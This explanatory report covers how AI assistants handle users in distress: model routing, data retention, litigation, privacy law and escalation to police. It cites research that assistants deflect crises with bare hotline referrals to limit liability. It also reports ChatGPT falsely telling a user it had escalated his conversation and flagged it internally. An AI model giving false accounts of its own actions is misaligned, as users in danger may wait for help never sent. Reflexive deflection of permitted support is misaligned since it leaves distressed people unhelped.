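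Ajmani and colleagues also interviewed 16 clinicians and advocates, who worried that assistants might replace human support. They suggested that assistants take small steps to prepare users to accept human support, such as asking whom they could go to tomorrow or helping them practice a difficult conversation. These steps could give some immediate help to someone who says they aren't ready to call a helpline, which repeating the phone number doesn't do.

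### Whose risk the response reduces

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues argue in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (2026) that some assistants respond to a crisis mainly in ways that limit the developer's liability. Such an assistant readily discusses how to feel less sad, but when the danger is greater, it refuses to continue or repeats a standard referral. A teenager who opens up for the first time and gets only a hotline number may feel dismissed and be less likely to seek help again.

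Kaveladze and colleagues propose that assistants act more like the teachers and religious leaders whom suicide prevention programs train to notice distress. The assistant would ask directly about risk, keep talking, and work with the user on a next step, such as practicing a call to a crisis line. It would still recommend emergency care when appropriate, even if the user objected. To make this less risky for companies, they suggest legal protection for developers that follow agreed guidelines.

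The argument that companies act from fear of liability relies mostly on how their assistants behave, but refusing to discuss methods of suicide can protect the user as well as the company. OpenAI's sample replies also continue the conversation rather than end it. But Rottenberg's chatbot kept talking to her for months, so continuing the conversation isn't enough on its own.

Several members of the group work or have worked for Microsoft, which makes an AI assistant, and two work for LivingWorks, which trains people in suicide prevention. Many of them also worked on the survey of 53 users, so the two papers do not independently support the same conclusion.

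### The dispute over switching models

On September 2, 2025, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI's tests had shown that reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently. A week earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide had sued the company.

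In late September, users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages, even harmless ones. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025) examined 48 exchanges with a persona named Nexus. When Lex typed "Distil that last reply for me", the chosen model answered. When Lex typed "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", the request went to a model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Lex concluded that the system was reacting to any personal or emotional language rather than to distress. One user's 48 exchanges can't establish a general rule, and Lex was openly hostile to the system, but the technology news site The Decoder reported that other users had found similar results.

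Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that OpenAI was testing such a system. In his reply, quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that ChatGPT might switch models when conversations touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The switch applied to individual messages and was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

Turley's description covered far more than acute distress. Nadia might mention her late mother while asking for a recipe, which is emotional but no sign of a crisis. Users couldn't turn off the model switching, and Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that it also wasn't clear to them when it happened. One subscriber argued that adults should be able to choose the model that suits their tolerance for risk. Nield compared the complaints to those of someone forced to watch television with the parental controls on in a house with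 no children.

In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Complaints about secretly switching models*, a user reported that the screen still displayed "GPT-4o" after a newer model had replaced it. The user could accept the newer model but wanted to know which one was answering. The user also described a deep emotional bond with GPT-4o, which OpenAI may see as a sign of unhealthy reliance and a reason for more caution. But the complaint about the label is reasonable whether or not the attachment is healthy.

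Turley's offer to name the model on request only helps users who already suspect a switch. A visible notice would fix this. Some people would find it hurtful to read that they seem distressed, but the notice could just name the model and offer a way to switch back.

According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, on October 3 the company began sending these messages to an updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model that now handled distress as well as the reasoning model did. On October 14, chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company had mitigated "the serious mental health issues" and could safely relax its restrictions in most cases, as Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported. The evaluations OpenAI published two weeks later support the claim that its replies had improved, but they don't show that its users' mental health had improved.

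About four months after GPT-5's launch, OpenAI removed automatic routing for free users and those on its $5 plan, including the routing of messages that showed distress. It kept the system for Plus and Pro subscribers. The Decoder, citing *WIRED*, reported that slow replies from reasoning models had reduced daily use and that the routing was expensive. OpenAI justified the change by saying that its new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, now did better on safety tests.

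OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, so the users who had fought to keep talking to it could no longer choose it. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reported that a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, now gave Plus and Pro subscribers both quick and carefully reasoned replies. It is unclear whether ChatGPT can still send a message to a different model when it detects signs of distress. If one model handles everything, it can still become more cautious when it infers distress, but there is no longer a change of model for users to discover.

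## What is stored, for how long, and who can obtain it

A conversation in which an assistant detects distress can leave several records, and some may outlast the distress by years. After Nadia's conversation about swapping a shift, the company has the transcript. If a classifier scored her messages, the company may also keep the score and any flag. An employee who read the conversation may have noted a judgment, such as "no immediate danger". In ChatGPT, a model may have written a safety summary for use in later conversations, and the ordinary memory feature may have saved that Nadia works nights at a hospital.

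The transcript is the most revealing of these records, but it also lets someone check the others. Anyone who reads it can see that Nadia was asking about a shift. A score of 0.6 for "possible suicidal intent" contains only the inference, so once the transcript is gone, she can hardly show that the inference was wrong.

### How long companies keep each record

The table compares ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Replika (a companion app for adults). It draws on OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) and announcement of safety summaries, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and Replika's *Privacy Policy*. "Not stated" means these documents give no specific period.

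| Record | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini | Replika |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 24 months for text, 12 for photos, videos and voice |
| Conversation flagged for breaking the rules | Not stated, but may be longer | Up to 2 years | Not stated, but may be longer | Not stated |
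| Conversation read by a reviewer | Not stated | Not stated | Up to 3 years | Not stated |
| Classifier score | Not stated | Up to 7 years if flagged for breaking the rules | Not stated | Not stated |
| Reviewer's note | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Safety summary | "A limited time" | None described | None described | None described |
| Memory | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Not stated | Saved instructions stay until the user deletes them | Until the account closes, then up to 60 days |

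Anthropic is the only one of the four that says how long it keeps scores. It erases an ordinary chat within 30 days of the user deleting it. If its systems have flagged the chat as a violation of its usage policy, it may keep the text for up to two years and the score for up to seven, so it could hold the score for five years after deleting the text.

It is unclear whether this applies to someone like Nadia. Anthropic's crisis banner is meant to offer help, not enforce rules, but the company doesn't say whether a flag for possible suicidal thinking can also count as a flag for a violation. An earlier help page, *How long do you store personal data*, gave a seven-year retention period for classification scores from all Anthropic products, whether or not anyone had broken a rule. The current wording is narrower, and Anthropic could settle the question by adding a sentence that excludes crisis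 scores.

OpenAI may keep data after a user deletes it if the company has banned the content or the account, or for general "safety and security reasons", and it sets no time limit in either case. Companies have a good reason to keep evidence of rule-breaking, since a fraudster could otherwise delete it and open a new account. That reason doesn't apply to people who are merely unhappy, but OpenAI's exceptions are broad enough to cover them too.

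Replika uses automated systems and, where necessary, human reviewers to detect messages that suggest a crisis. It gives no separate retention period for the resulting flags. The legal ground for this detection is usually Replika's "legitimate interests", and it keeps data collected on that ground for as long as the user has an account, or longer if a legal dispute might arise. If this rule covers crisis flags, a flag could outlast the message that triggered it, which Replika keeps for 24 months. Where a law requires the detection, Replika relies on its legal obligations instead, and it may keep data on that ground for up to ten years.

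How long Google keeps a chat depends more on human review than on flagging. Once a reviewer has read a chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if the user deletes the original. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, and says this is why deleting the original doesn't delete the reviewed copy. This makes it harder for a reviewer to identify Nadia, but it also means she can't find or delete the copy.

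### What deletion leaves behind

When a user deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from their history immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. A file saved to the user's library, such as an uploaded diary page, stays there until the user deletes it separately, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Memories also have their own delete control.

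OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting a conversation also deletes a safety summary based on it. If it doesn't, Nadia could delete her own words and a model's paraphrase of them would remain. The company may have good reasons to keep its detection rules vague, because people who knew the thresholds could word their messages to avoid them. But publishing how many days it keeps a summary would reveal much less.

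Training creates copies that are even harder to delete. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that six leading US developers train their models on what users type, and only some let users opt out. If Nadia has allowed OpenAI to train on her chats, deleting them doesn't affect any copy that OpenAI has already de-identified. Anthropic may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user permits training. It leaves deleted chats out of future training, but it doesn't remove them from models it has already trained or from training runs under way.

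De-identification also works poorly on personal stories. A program can remove a nurse's name and phone number, but a colleague might still recognize her if she wrote that she hadn't slept since Sunday, wanted to swap her Friday shift and was looking for a home for an old dog.

### Staff, advertisers and thieves

Companies sometimes use outside workers to read chats. OpenAI's policy lets it share personal data with vendors, including providers of "support and safety services". In a proposed class action covered in Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users allege that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in another case, OpenAI argued that the user had consented by accepting its terms and privacy policy, which state that it may disclose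 prompts to third parties.

That argument may succeed in court, but it doesn't answer Nissenbaum's objection that a new recipient can make a harmless flow of information harmful. Accepting general terms when opening an account is also very different from agreeing to let a contractor read about one's despair two years later. Google more directly warns users not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but that advice is hard to follow for someone who has nobody else to tell.

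Advertising policies differ more than retention policies. Anthropic keeps Claude free of ads and doesn't sell users' data, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Google doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and promises to tell users if that changes. In December 2025, Meta began using conversations with its assistant to personalize ads (Naidu, *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, 2025). It makes an exception for sensitive subjects such as health, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026).

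OpenAI shows ads to people on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company uses past chats to choose ads only if the user consents. Users who refuse may still see generic ads based on limited information, such as the current chat and the time of day. The study of donated ChatGPT histories found that both can be weak clues to depression. When OpenAI announced its advertising plans in January 2026, it said ads would not appear near conversations about mental health.

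To apply such an exception, a company has to recognize which conversations are about health, so even a rule that protects users requires inferring something about them. The exception may also miss the conversations that reveal the most. Nadia never mentioned her health, so a system might treat her message as a question about work schedules and show her an ad for sleeping tablets because she wrote that she hadn't slept.

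Records can also be stolen despite these policies. A hacker stole the records of tens of thousands of patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. In 2020, the hacker demanded money from the company and then from patients, threatening to publish what the patients had told their therapists. An assistant used by hundreds of millions of people is a far larger target. Encryption and limits on staff access reduce the risk, but only deleting a conversation guarantees that a later thief won't find it.

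### Subpoenas and lawsuits

In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit before trial, each side has to give the other relevant documents. The user is often the easiest person to ask for chat records. If Nadia sued her hospital over an injury and claimed emotional distress, the hospital's lawyers could ask her for what she had typed to an assistant about her mood. They wouldn't need to send OpenAI a subpoena, which is a legal demand for evidence or testimony.

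American police generally need a warrant to obtain the content of someone's conversations from a company. But OpenAI reserves the right to share data without a court order, for instance to keep users or the public safe.

Private chatbot conversations now appear in court fairly often. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* article saying this has happened to "a growing number of Americans". In December 2026, a US federal judge ordered the release of ChatGPT conversations linked to a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Eight victims died in the shooting, so the case for releasing the records was unusually strong.

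### The order to keep deleted chats

A copyright lawsuit over newspaper articles exposed far more conversations than any case about a user's own conduct. *The New York Times* and other publishers are suing OpenAI and wanted ChatGPT's output as evidence. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve output it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paid personal accounts, the Team plan for small businesses, and most developers who use OpenAI's models. It didn't cover the Enterprise and Edu plans or developers whose contracts ruled out any retention.

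OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, and it fought the order. Many users were angry to learn that their deleted chats still existed. One post expressing disbelief received more than a million views, according to VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order*. Users who regretted confiding in ChatGPT could not have those conversations destroyed.

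OpenAI's obligation to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025. In an October update, OpenAI said it would still store some data from April to September 2025 because the newspaper continued to demand it. It said this would not include data from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Only a small legal and security team could access the stored data, and OpenAI gave no date for deleting it.

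By then the publishers were also seeking a large sample of older chats. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million randomly sampled conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, excluding business accounts, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). The sample ends before the preservation order began, so it didn't include the deleted chats from 2025.

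OpenAI had offered to search for conversations that involved the publishers' work and produce only those. Wang rejected this, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. The courts accepted that conversations with none of the publishers' text could still be relevant to OpenAI's fair use defense. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), Wang considered it sufficient for users' privacy to reduce the logs from tens of billions to 20 million, remove identifying details, and restrict how the parties could use the material through a protective order. Stein found that she had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

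The reduction makes it unlikely that any particular conversation is in the sample, but the sample still contains many sensitive ones. OpenAI estimates that about one message in 2,000 contains signs of suicidal thinking. If the same share of these conversations did, the publishers would have about 10,000 of them. The number could well be higher, since a conversation usually contains several messages. Hardly any would have much to do with journalism, so OpenAI's proposed search would have kept most of them from the publishers. However, it would also have let OpenAI choose the evidence against itself.

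Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang told OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles.

### Why an assistant has no therapist's privilege

If Nadia had told a psychotherapist that her colleagues would manage better without her, a legal protection called privilege would usually have prevented a court from forcing either of them to reveal it. The US Supreme Court recognized this privilege for federal courts in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which a family sought a social worker's notes from counseling a police officer who had shot and killed their relative. The privilege covers confidential communications with a licensed therapist during diagnosis or treatment. An assistant has no license and owes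 no professional duty of confidentiality, and its maker warns in its privacy policy that the company may disclose what users write.

That warning can count against the user. In *United States v. Heppner*, decided in February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff held that attorney-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's policy allowed the company to share users' data with the authorities. The case concerned legal matters, but the same reasoning would apply to someone who used Claude as a therapist.

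OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for an "AI privilege". *OpenAI is reading your conversations with ChatGPT* (Smith, 2025) quotes an interview in which he called it "very screwed up" that a lawsuit could force the company to produce people's most sensitive conversations, and said that these conversations deserve the same privacy as talks with a therapist. In a 2025 *New York Times* essay, the historian Nils Gilman proposed a more detailed version. It would protect conversations in which people seek counsel or work through their emotions, but include a duty to warn of serious threats.

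*Jaffee* gives weaker support for extending privilege to ChatGPT conversations than it seems to. The Supreme Court reasoned that protecting therapy would cause courts to lose little evidence, because patients who feared exposure would not speak openly in the first place. But many people already discuss suicide with ChatGPT, though those chats aren't privileged, so the evidence already exists. They may not know the chats are unprotected, however, and might confide less as more of them appear in court. Fairness is a better argument, because a person who can't afford a therapist, or can't find one at 3 a.m., arguably deserves no less protection than one who can.

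Privilege would also disadvantage people other than the user. It normally belongs to the patient, so the family of a user who died might be able to waive it and sue the company. People whom a user had injured could not waive it, and might never learn what the company knew. This would protect OpenAI in such cases, which is a reason to treat Altman's proposal with some caution. Gilman's duty to warn would help potential victims, but only if a person or an automated system looked for threats. Users would then have more protection from courts, but companies would monitor them more.

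A legal privilege wouldn't stop a company from reading, storing or training on conversations. The surest way to keep a chat out of court is for the company not to store it. A court can order a company to suspend deletion, as Judge Wang did, but such an order is much harder to apply to data the company never stores. Axios reports that Meta is introducing an "Incognito Chat" mode in which its servers process a question without storing it, much as Apple's do for some requests.

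### Two cases of distress data put to other uses

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose volunteers answer text messages from people in crisis. In 2018 it launched Loris.ai, a company that sells software to help customer service staff write more sympathetic replies. The charity held a stake in the company and gave it data from crisis conversations, with personal details removed. When *Politico* reported this in January 2022, the charity first defended the data sharing, saying that the data was anonymous and that its terms of service disclosed such sharing. Within days it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had.

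Nobody seems to have identified a texter from the data, and income from Loris could have helped pay for the crisis line. People objected because data given for one purpose was used for another. Someone who texts a crisis line wants urgent help, and is in no condition to study the terms or consider whether their words should be used to improve how a retailer handles complaints. The case is uncomfortable for AI companies because they also rely on de-identification and acceptance of terms when they train models on users' chats.

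BetterHelp, an online therapy company, used its clients' data for advertising. People who signed up answered questions about matters such as depression, suicidal thoughts and medication, and BetterHelp promised to keep their answers private. In March 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had shared email addresses and information from the questionnaire with Facebook, Snapchat and other platforms. In one campaign, it used data on who had previously been in therapy to have Facebook find similar people to advertise to. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising, but did not admit wrongdoing.

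An email address became health information in this case because it came from a therapy company, which let Facebook infer that its owner was seeking therapy. BetterHelp had disguised many addresses by hashing them, converting each into a fixed string of characters, but Facebook could hash its own users' addresses in the same way and look for matches.

Replika's current practice somewhat resembles this. It never uses conversations for advertising, but outside Europe and Brazil it shares hashed email addresses and records of sign-ups and purchases with advertising partners such as Meta and Google. Users in American states with applicable privacy laws can opt out. Paying for a companion app reveals less than paying for therapy, and Replika discloses the sharing. Still, an advertising company could draw conclusions about a user's loneliness from this data without reading any messages.

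The FTC's case against BetterHelp relied heavily on the company's broken promises. A company that promises less is harder to accuse of deception. Axios similarly says that few rules directly govern how chatbot companies may exploit what users confide, so the companies' promises matter a great deal.

### How European law treats an inferred condition

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats data about a person's physical or mental health as a special category, which companies may not process unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. A diagnosis that Nadia typed would plainly belong in this category. A company's guess about her health is a less obvious case, but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the category broadly.

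Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare private interests. An ethics commission would publish part of the declaration online, including the name of a spouse or partner. Because a reader can usually deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name, the EU Court of Justice held that publishing the name counted as processing special-category data. In a 2023 case about Meta, C-252/21, the court added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A false conclusion that Nadia is suicidal would therefore be health data, just as a true one would.

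This broad reading could extend the special category to almost any long conversation, even one about recipes, because an assistant could infer something about health from it. One sensible limit would be to apply the strict rules only once a company draws the inference, for instance by scoring a message for suicidal intent. In November 2025, a leaked draft of the European Commission's planned GDPR reforms went much further and would have protected only data that directly reveals a condition. The Commission left that change out of the proposal it published.

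If crisis scores are health data, some companies need a stronger justification than they give. OpenAI's European policy cites legitimate interests as one basis for protecting users' safety, but that is not among the exceptions for health data. The policy also cites "vital interests", for example when OpenAI alerts parents about a teenager. For health data, this exception applies only if the person is physically or legally incapable of consenting, for example because they are unconscious. A nurse who can type full sentences about her shifts is unlikely to meet that condition.

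Explicit consent is another exception, and Replika relies on it. Replika tells users not to share health information, then treats anyone in Europe who still shares it after seeing the notice as having explicitly consented. Ignoring an instruction is probably not explicit consent. A company could instead ask users directly when they open an account, for example, whether it may check their messages for signs of crisis, but some people who would benefit from the check would say no.

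The EU AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Act bans these systems in workplaces and schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and elsewhere requires those who use them to inform the people exposed to them. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the definition includes systems that infer emotion from the way a person types, but not from the content of the text. The rules would therefore apply if an assistant inferred despair from Nadia's trembling voice, but not if it inferred it from the words she typed.

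### How American law treats it

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, binds health insurers, most health care providers and the companies that handle data for them, though many Americans assume it protects anything they say about their health. Nadia's hospital must follow HIPAA when storing her patients' records, but the maker of a consumer chatbot generally doesn't have to when storing what Nadia says about herself. Chilcott points out in *AI Therapist* that even where HIPAA applies, it lets organizations share de-identified data without the patient's consent.

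Washington passed the My Health My Data Act in response to this gap, and most of it took effect in March 2024. It covers mental health and expressly includes information that a company infers from other data, including by machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such data unless the data is necessary for a service the person requested. People can ask to see the data and have it deleted, and they can sue if a company breaks the law. The Act has exceptions, including for preventing fraud, harassment and illegal activity, but none clearly covers checking whether a law-abiding adult is suicidal. The state's chatbot law, which will require such checks, should help companies justify making the inference, but not necessarily storing it.

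Anthropic's *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy*, written for users in Washington and states with similar laws, defines health data to include any information that might be used to infer it. The uses it lists for this data include investigating violations of Anthropic's rules and protecting people's rights, but not checking for signs of distress.

OpenAI's US policy says, "We don’t process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." This is hard to reconcile with safety summaries, which record signs of suicidal thinking. The wording closely follows a California privacy law that lets people limit a company's use of sensitive data only if the company uses the data to infer characteristics. OpenAI could argue that an immediate risk of suicide is a temporary state rather than a characteristic. That distinction would be reasonable for a warning that expires within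 days, but much weaker for a record that lasts for years.

Nadia's most useful right under either the GDPR or the Washington law may be the right to see her data. She could ask a company for everything it holds about her mental health, including scores and summaries, then dispute errors or ask for them to be deleted. But she would first have to suspect that such records exist, and the company would have to accept that its inferences about her are health data.

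## When reviewers, relatives or police are told

Escalation means passing a flagged conversation to a human reviewer or telling someone outside the company about it. It is the hardest step to reverse. Nadia may be able to make a company delete its data about her, but that can't undo a call to her sister or a visit from the police. Escalation is also the step most likely to get someone in danger help that software can't give.

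### How a reviewer handles a flag

In its April 2026 account of how it deals with violence, OpenAI says that trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria that OpenAI doesn't publish. Checking one sentence can therefore expose much else that the user has written. To understand Nadia's remark that her colleagues would manage better without her, a reviewer would probably have to read about her ward, her insomnia and her dog.

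It is less clear who reads flags about suicide. OpenAI says people review flags before it alerts a teenager's parents, but if a flag can't lead to an alert, it may prompt no action. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, mentioned suicide to ChatGPT 213 times, and OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had no feature for alerting parents when he died.

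OpenAI gives no deadline for reviewing flagged conversations. The Pulitzer Center investigation describes a team that reads the most disturbing chats too late to help. A slow review does most of the privacy harm of a fast one and brings much less of the benefit, because a stranger still reads the conversation, but only after the crisis has passed.

OpenAI has also announced plans to encrypt messages so that its own staff can't normally read them. Automated systems would look for danger, and OpenAI says that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a "small, highly vetted team". Staff wouldn't read most users' conversations, but the systems' mistakes would be harder to find because nobody could read a random sample of the conversations they hadn't flagged.

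People other than safety reviewers also read chats. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) reports on leaked documents showing that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal information.

Users learn little about any of this. OpenAI tells people when it bans them and lets them appeal, but it doesn't promise to tell someone like Nadia that a person read her conversation and dismissed the flag. Asking the chatbot doesn't help either. After spending weeks in 2025 in a delusion that ChatGPT had encouraged, Allan Brooks asked it to report the episode to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally" and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) lists these among ChatGPT's false promises. A user in danger could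 believe such a promise and wait for help that nobody has sent.

### The line between suicide and violence

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might refer a user to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", out of respect for people's privacy.

Consent and awareness explain the difference better than privacy alone, because a conversation about attacking a neighbor is just as private as one about suicide. The neighbor hasn't agreed to the risk and can't guard against a threat she has never heard of. A suicidal adult at least knows about the danger and may be able to decide what to do about it. This distinction is hard to apply to someone who intends to kill other people and then themselves.

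OpenAI changed its policy for teenagers within three weeks. In September 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents. If it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, it would try to contact the authorities.

For adults, OpenAI's August 2025 position still seems to apply, though the company has not clearly restated it. In its April 2026 account, OpenAI promises to notify the police of imminent and credible risks to others. For adults at risk of self-harm, it says it offers crisis resources, encourages them to seek help and plans to notify a contact the user has chosen, through a feature that became Trusted Contact. It neither repeats nor withdraws its earlier statement about the police.

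A separate OpenAI policy on government requests for data permits more disclosure. In *Closing the Reporting Gap*, an article for a Minnesota law journal, Van Dort quotes the version in force since January 2026. It lets the company disclose data in an emergency if it thinks this is needed to prevent a person's death or serious injury. That person could be the user, so OpenAI could call the police about a suicidal user without breaking this policy.

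The policies of Google, Anthropic and Meta also don't specify exactly what an adult would have to type before someone called the police. Google's general policy on government requests lets it disclose data if it reasonably believes this could prevent a death or serious physical harm, and gives suicide prevention as an example. Anthropic says it responds to a flag for suicidal thinking by showing a banner with helplines, but its privacy policy also allows it to share data with the authorities. Meta has contacted emergency services about suicidal Facebook users for years.

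The law mostly lets companies decide whether to disclose a user's messages. Van Dort explains that US and Canadian law permit disclosure in an emergency but don't require it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online hosting services to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, but it is debatable whether a chatbot is one. The duty also wouldn't normally cover suicide, which is not a crime in EU countries.

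### Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account the previous June, after she described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed her posts, according to Van Dort. Some of them urged the company's leaders to alert the police, Christian writes in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter’s Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

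Two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained this decision in a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for AI. O'Leary (2026) wrote that the company had not found "credible and imminent planning", which its rules then required for a referral. The new, more flexible criteria allow for the possibility that someone who poses an imminent risk never tells ChatGPT the target, means or timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under these criteria.

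According to the letter, OpenAI received the expert advice behind the new criteria "several months ago", so it may have loosened its rules before the shooting. If it did, it could have rechecked the accounts it had banned under the stricter rules. O'Leary doesn't mention any such check.

Banning Van Rootselaar also did little to reduce the danger. She opened a second account that OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed, and the company found it only after her name became public. A ban may stop someone from misusing a tool, but it doesn't help a person in distress or warn anyone near them. OpenAI promised Solomon better detection of returning users, a direct line to Canadian police and periodic reviews of its automated thresholds for violence.

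Altman later apologized in a local newspaper for not alerting the police. By September, he and the company faced 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. Teachers, students and a principal who had been at the school accused OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). The suits also claim that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles its political relations, overruled a recommendation to call the police. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. British Columbia then sued, making a similar claim about the company's leadership, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

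OpenAI has asked the California court to dismiss the cases, arguing in part that they belong in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). It also denies that it had a duty to warn anyone. OpenAI defends the chatbot, saying it refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*).

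Those figures help OpenAI's case about how ChatGPT behaved, though the plaintiffs dispute the company's account of the conversations. They help less with what the company could have known, because 1,800 refusals to one person are a warning sign. However, those refusals are much easier to count after a massacre than to notice beforehand among hundreds of millions of users.

Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Eight months before the attack, the police would have received a report of violent scenarios without clear evidence of a plan. They might have combined it with other information about her, or visited once and closed the file.

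### Whether companies should have a duty to warn

Lawyers usually start from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who detained Poddar briefly and released him because he seemed rational. No one warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her. In 1976, the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. California later limited the duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim.

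OpenAI argues that it doesn't have this "special duty", and the comparison with a therapist is imperfect. A therapist has met the patient, can ask what a remark meant and can lose their license. OpenAI's reviewers, as the company describes them, read conversations but don't join them. Most of its users also never asked for treatment.

The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI has taken on part of the therapist's role. It looks for dangerous users, trains people to assess them and consults mental health experts on difficult cases. It may also have more of a user's words than a therapist hears in a year. *Tarasoff* rests largely on the fact that a potential victim can't protect herself from a danger only someone else knows about, which is true whether a psychologist or a software company knows about it.

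The therapist comparison gives much less support to reporting suicidal users. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not warned a patient's parents that she might kill herself. The court thought confidentiality should normally prevail when only the patient is in danger. OpenAI took a similar position in August 2025.

A duty to warn could also increase violence. The economist Griffin Edwards estimated in 2014 that state laws requiring therapists to warn had increased homicides by about 5 percent. Patients may have stopped confiding violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided patients who had them. Comparing states can't show which, if either, happened, and other differences between them could explain some of the increase. But people can stop confiding in a chatbot even more easily than they can leave a therapist.

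Van Dort favors mandatory reporting anyway. Companies would have to send serious threats to a tipline, where experts would decide which ones to pass on to the police. The model is the American system for child exploitation material, in which companies must report what they find to a national center or pay fines of up to $850,000. The tipline would take the decision away from executives who may worry about their company's image, and it could let trained reviewers dismiss a novelist's murder scene before police went to the novelist's home.

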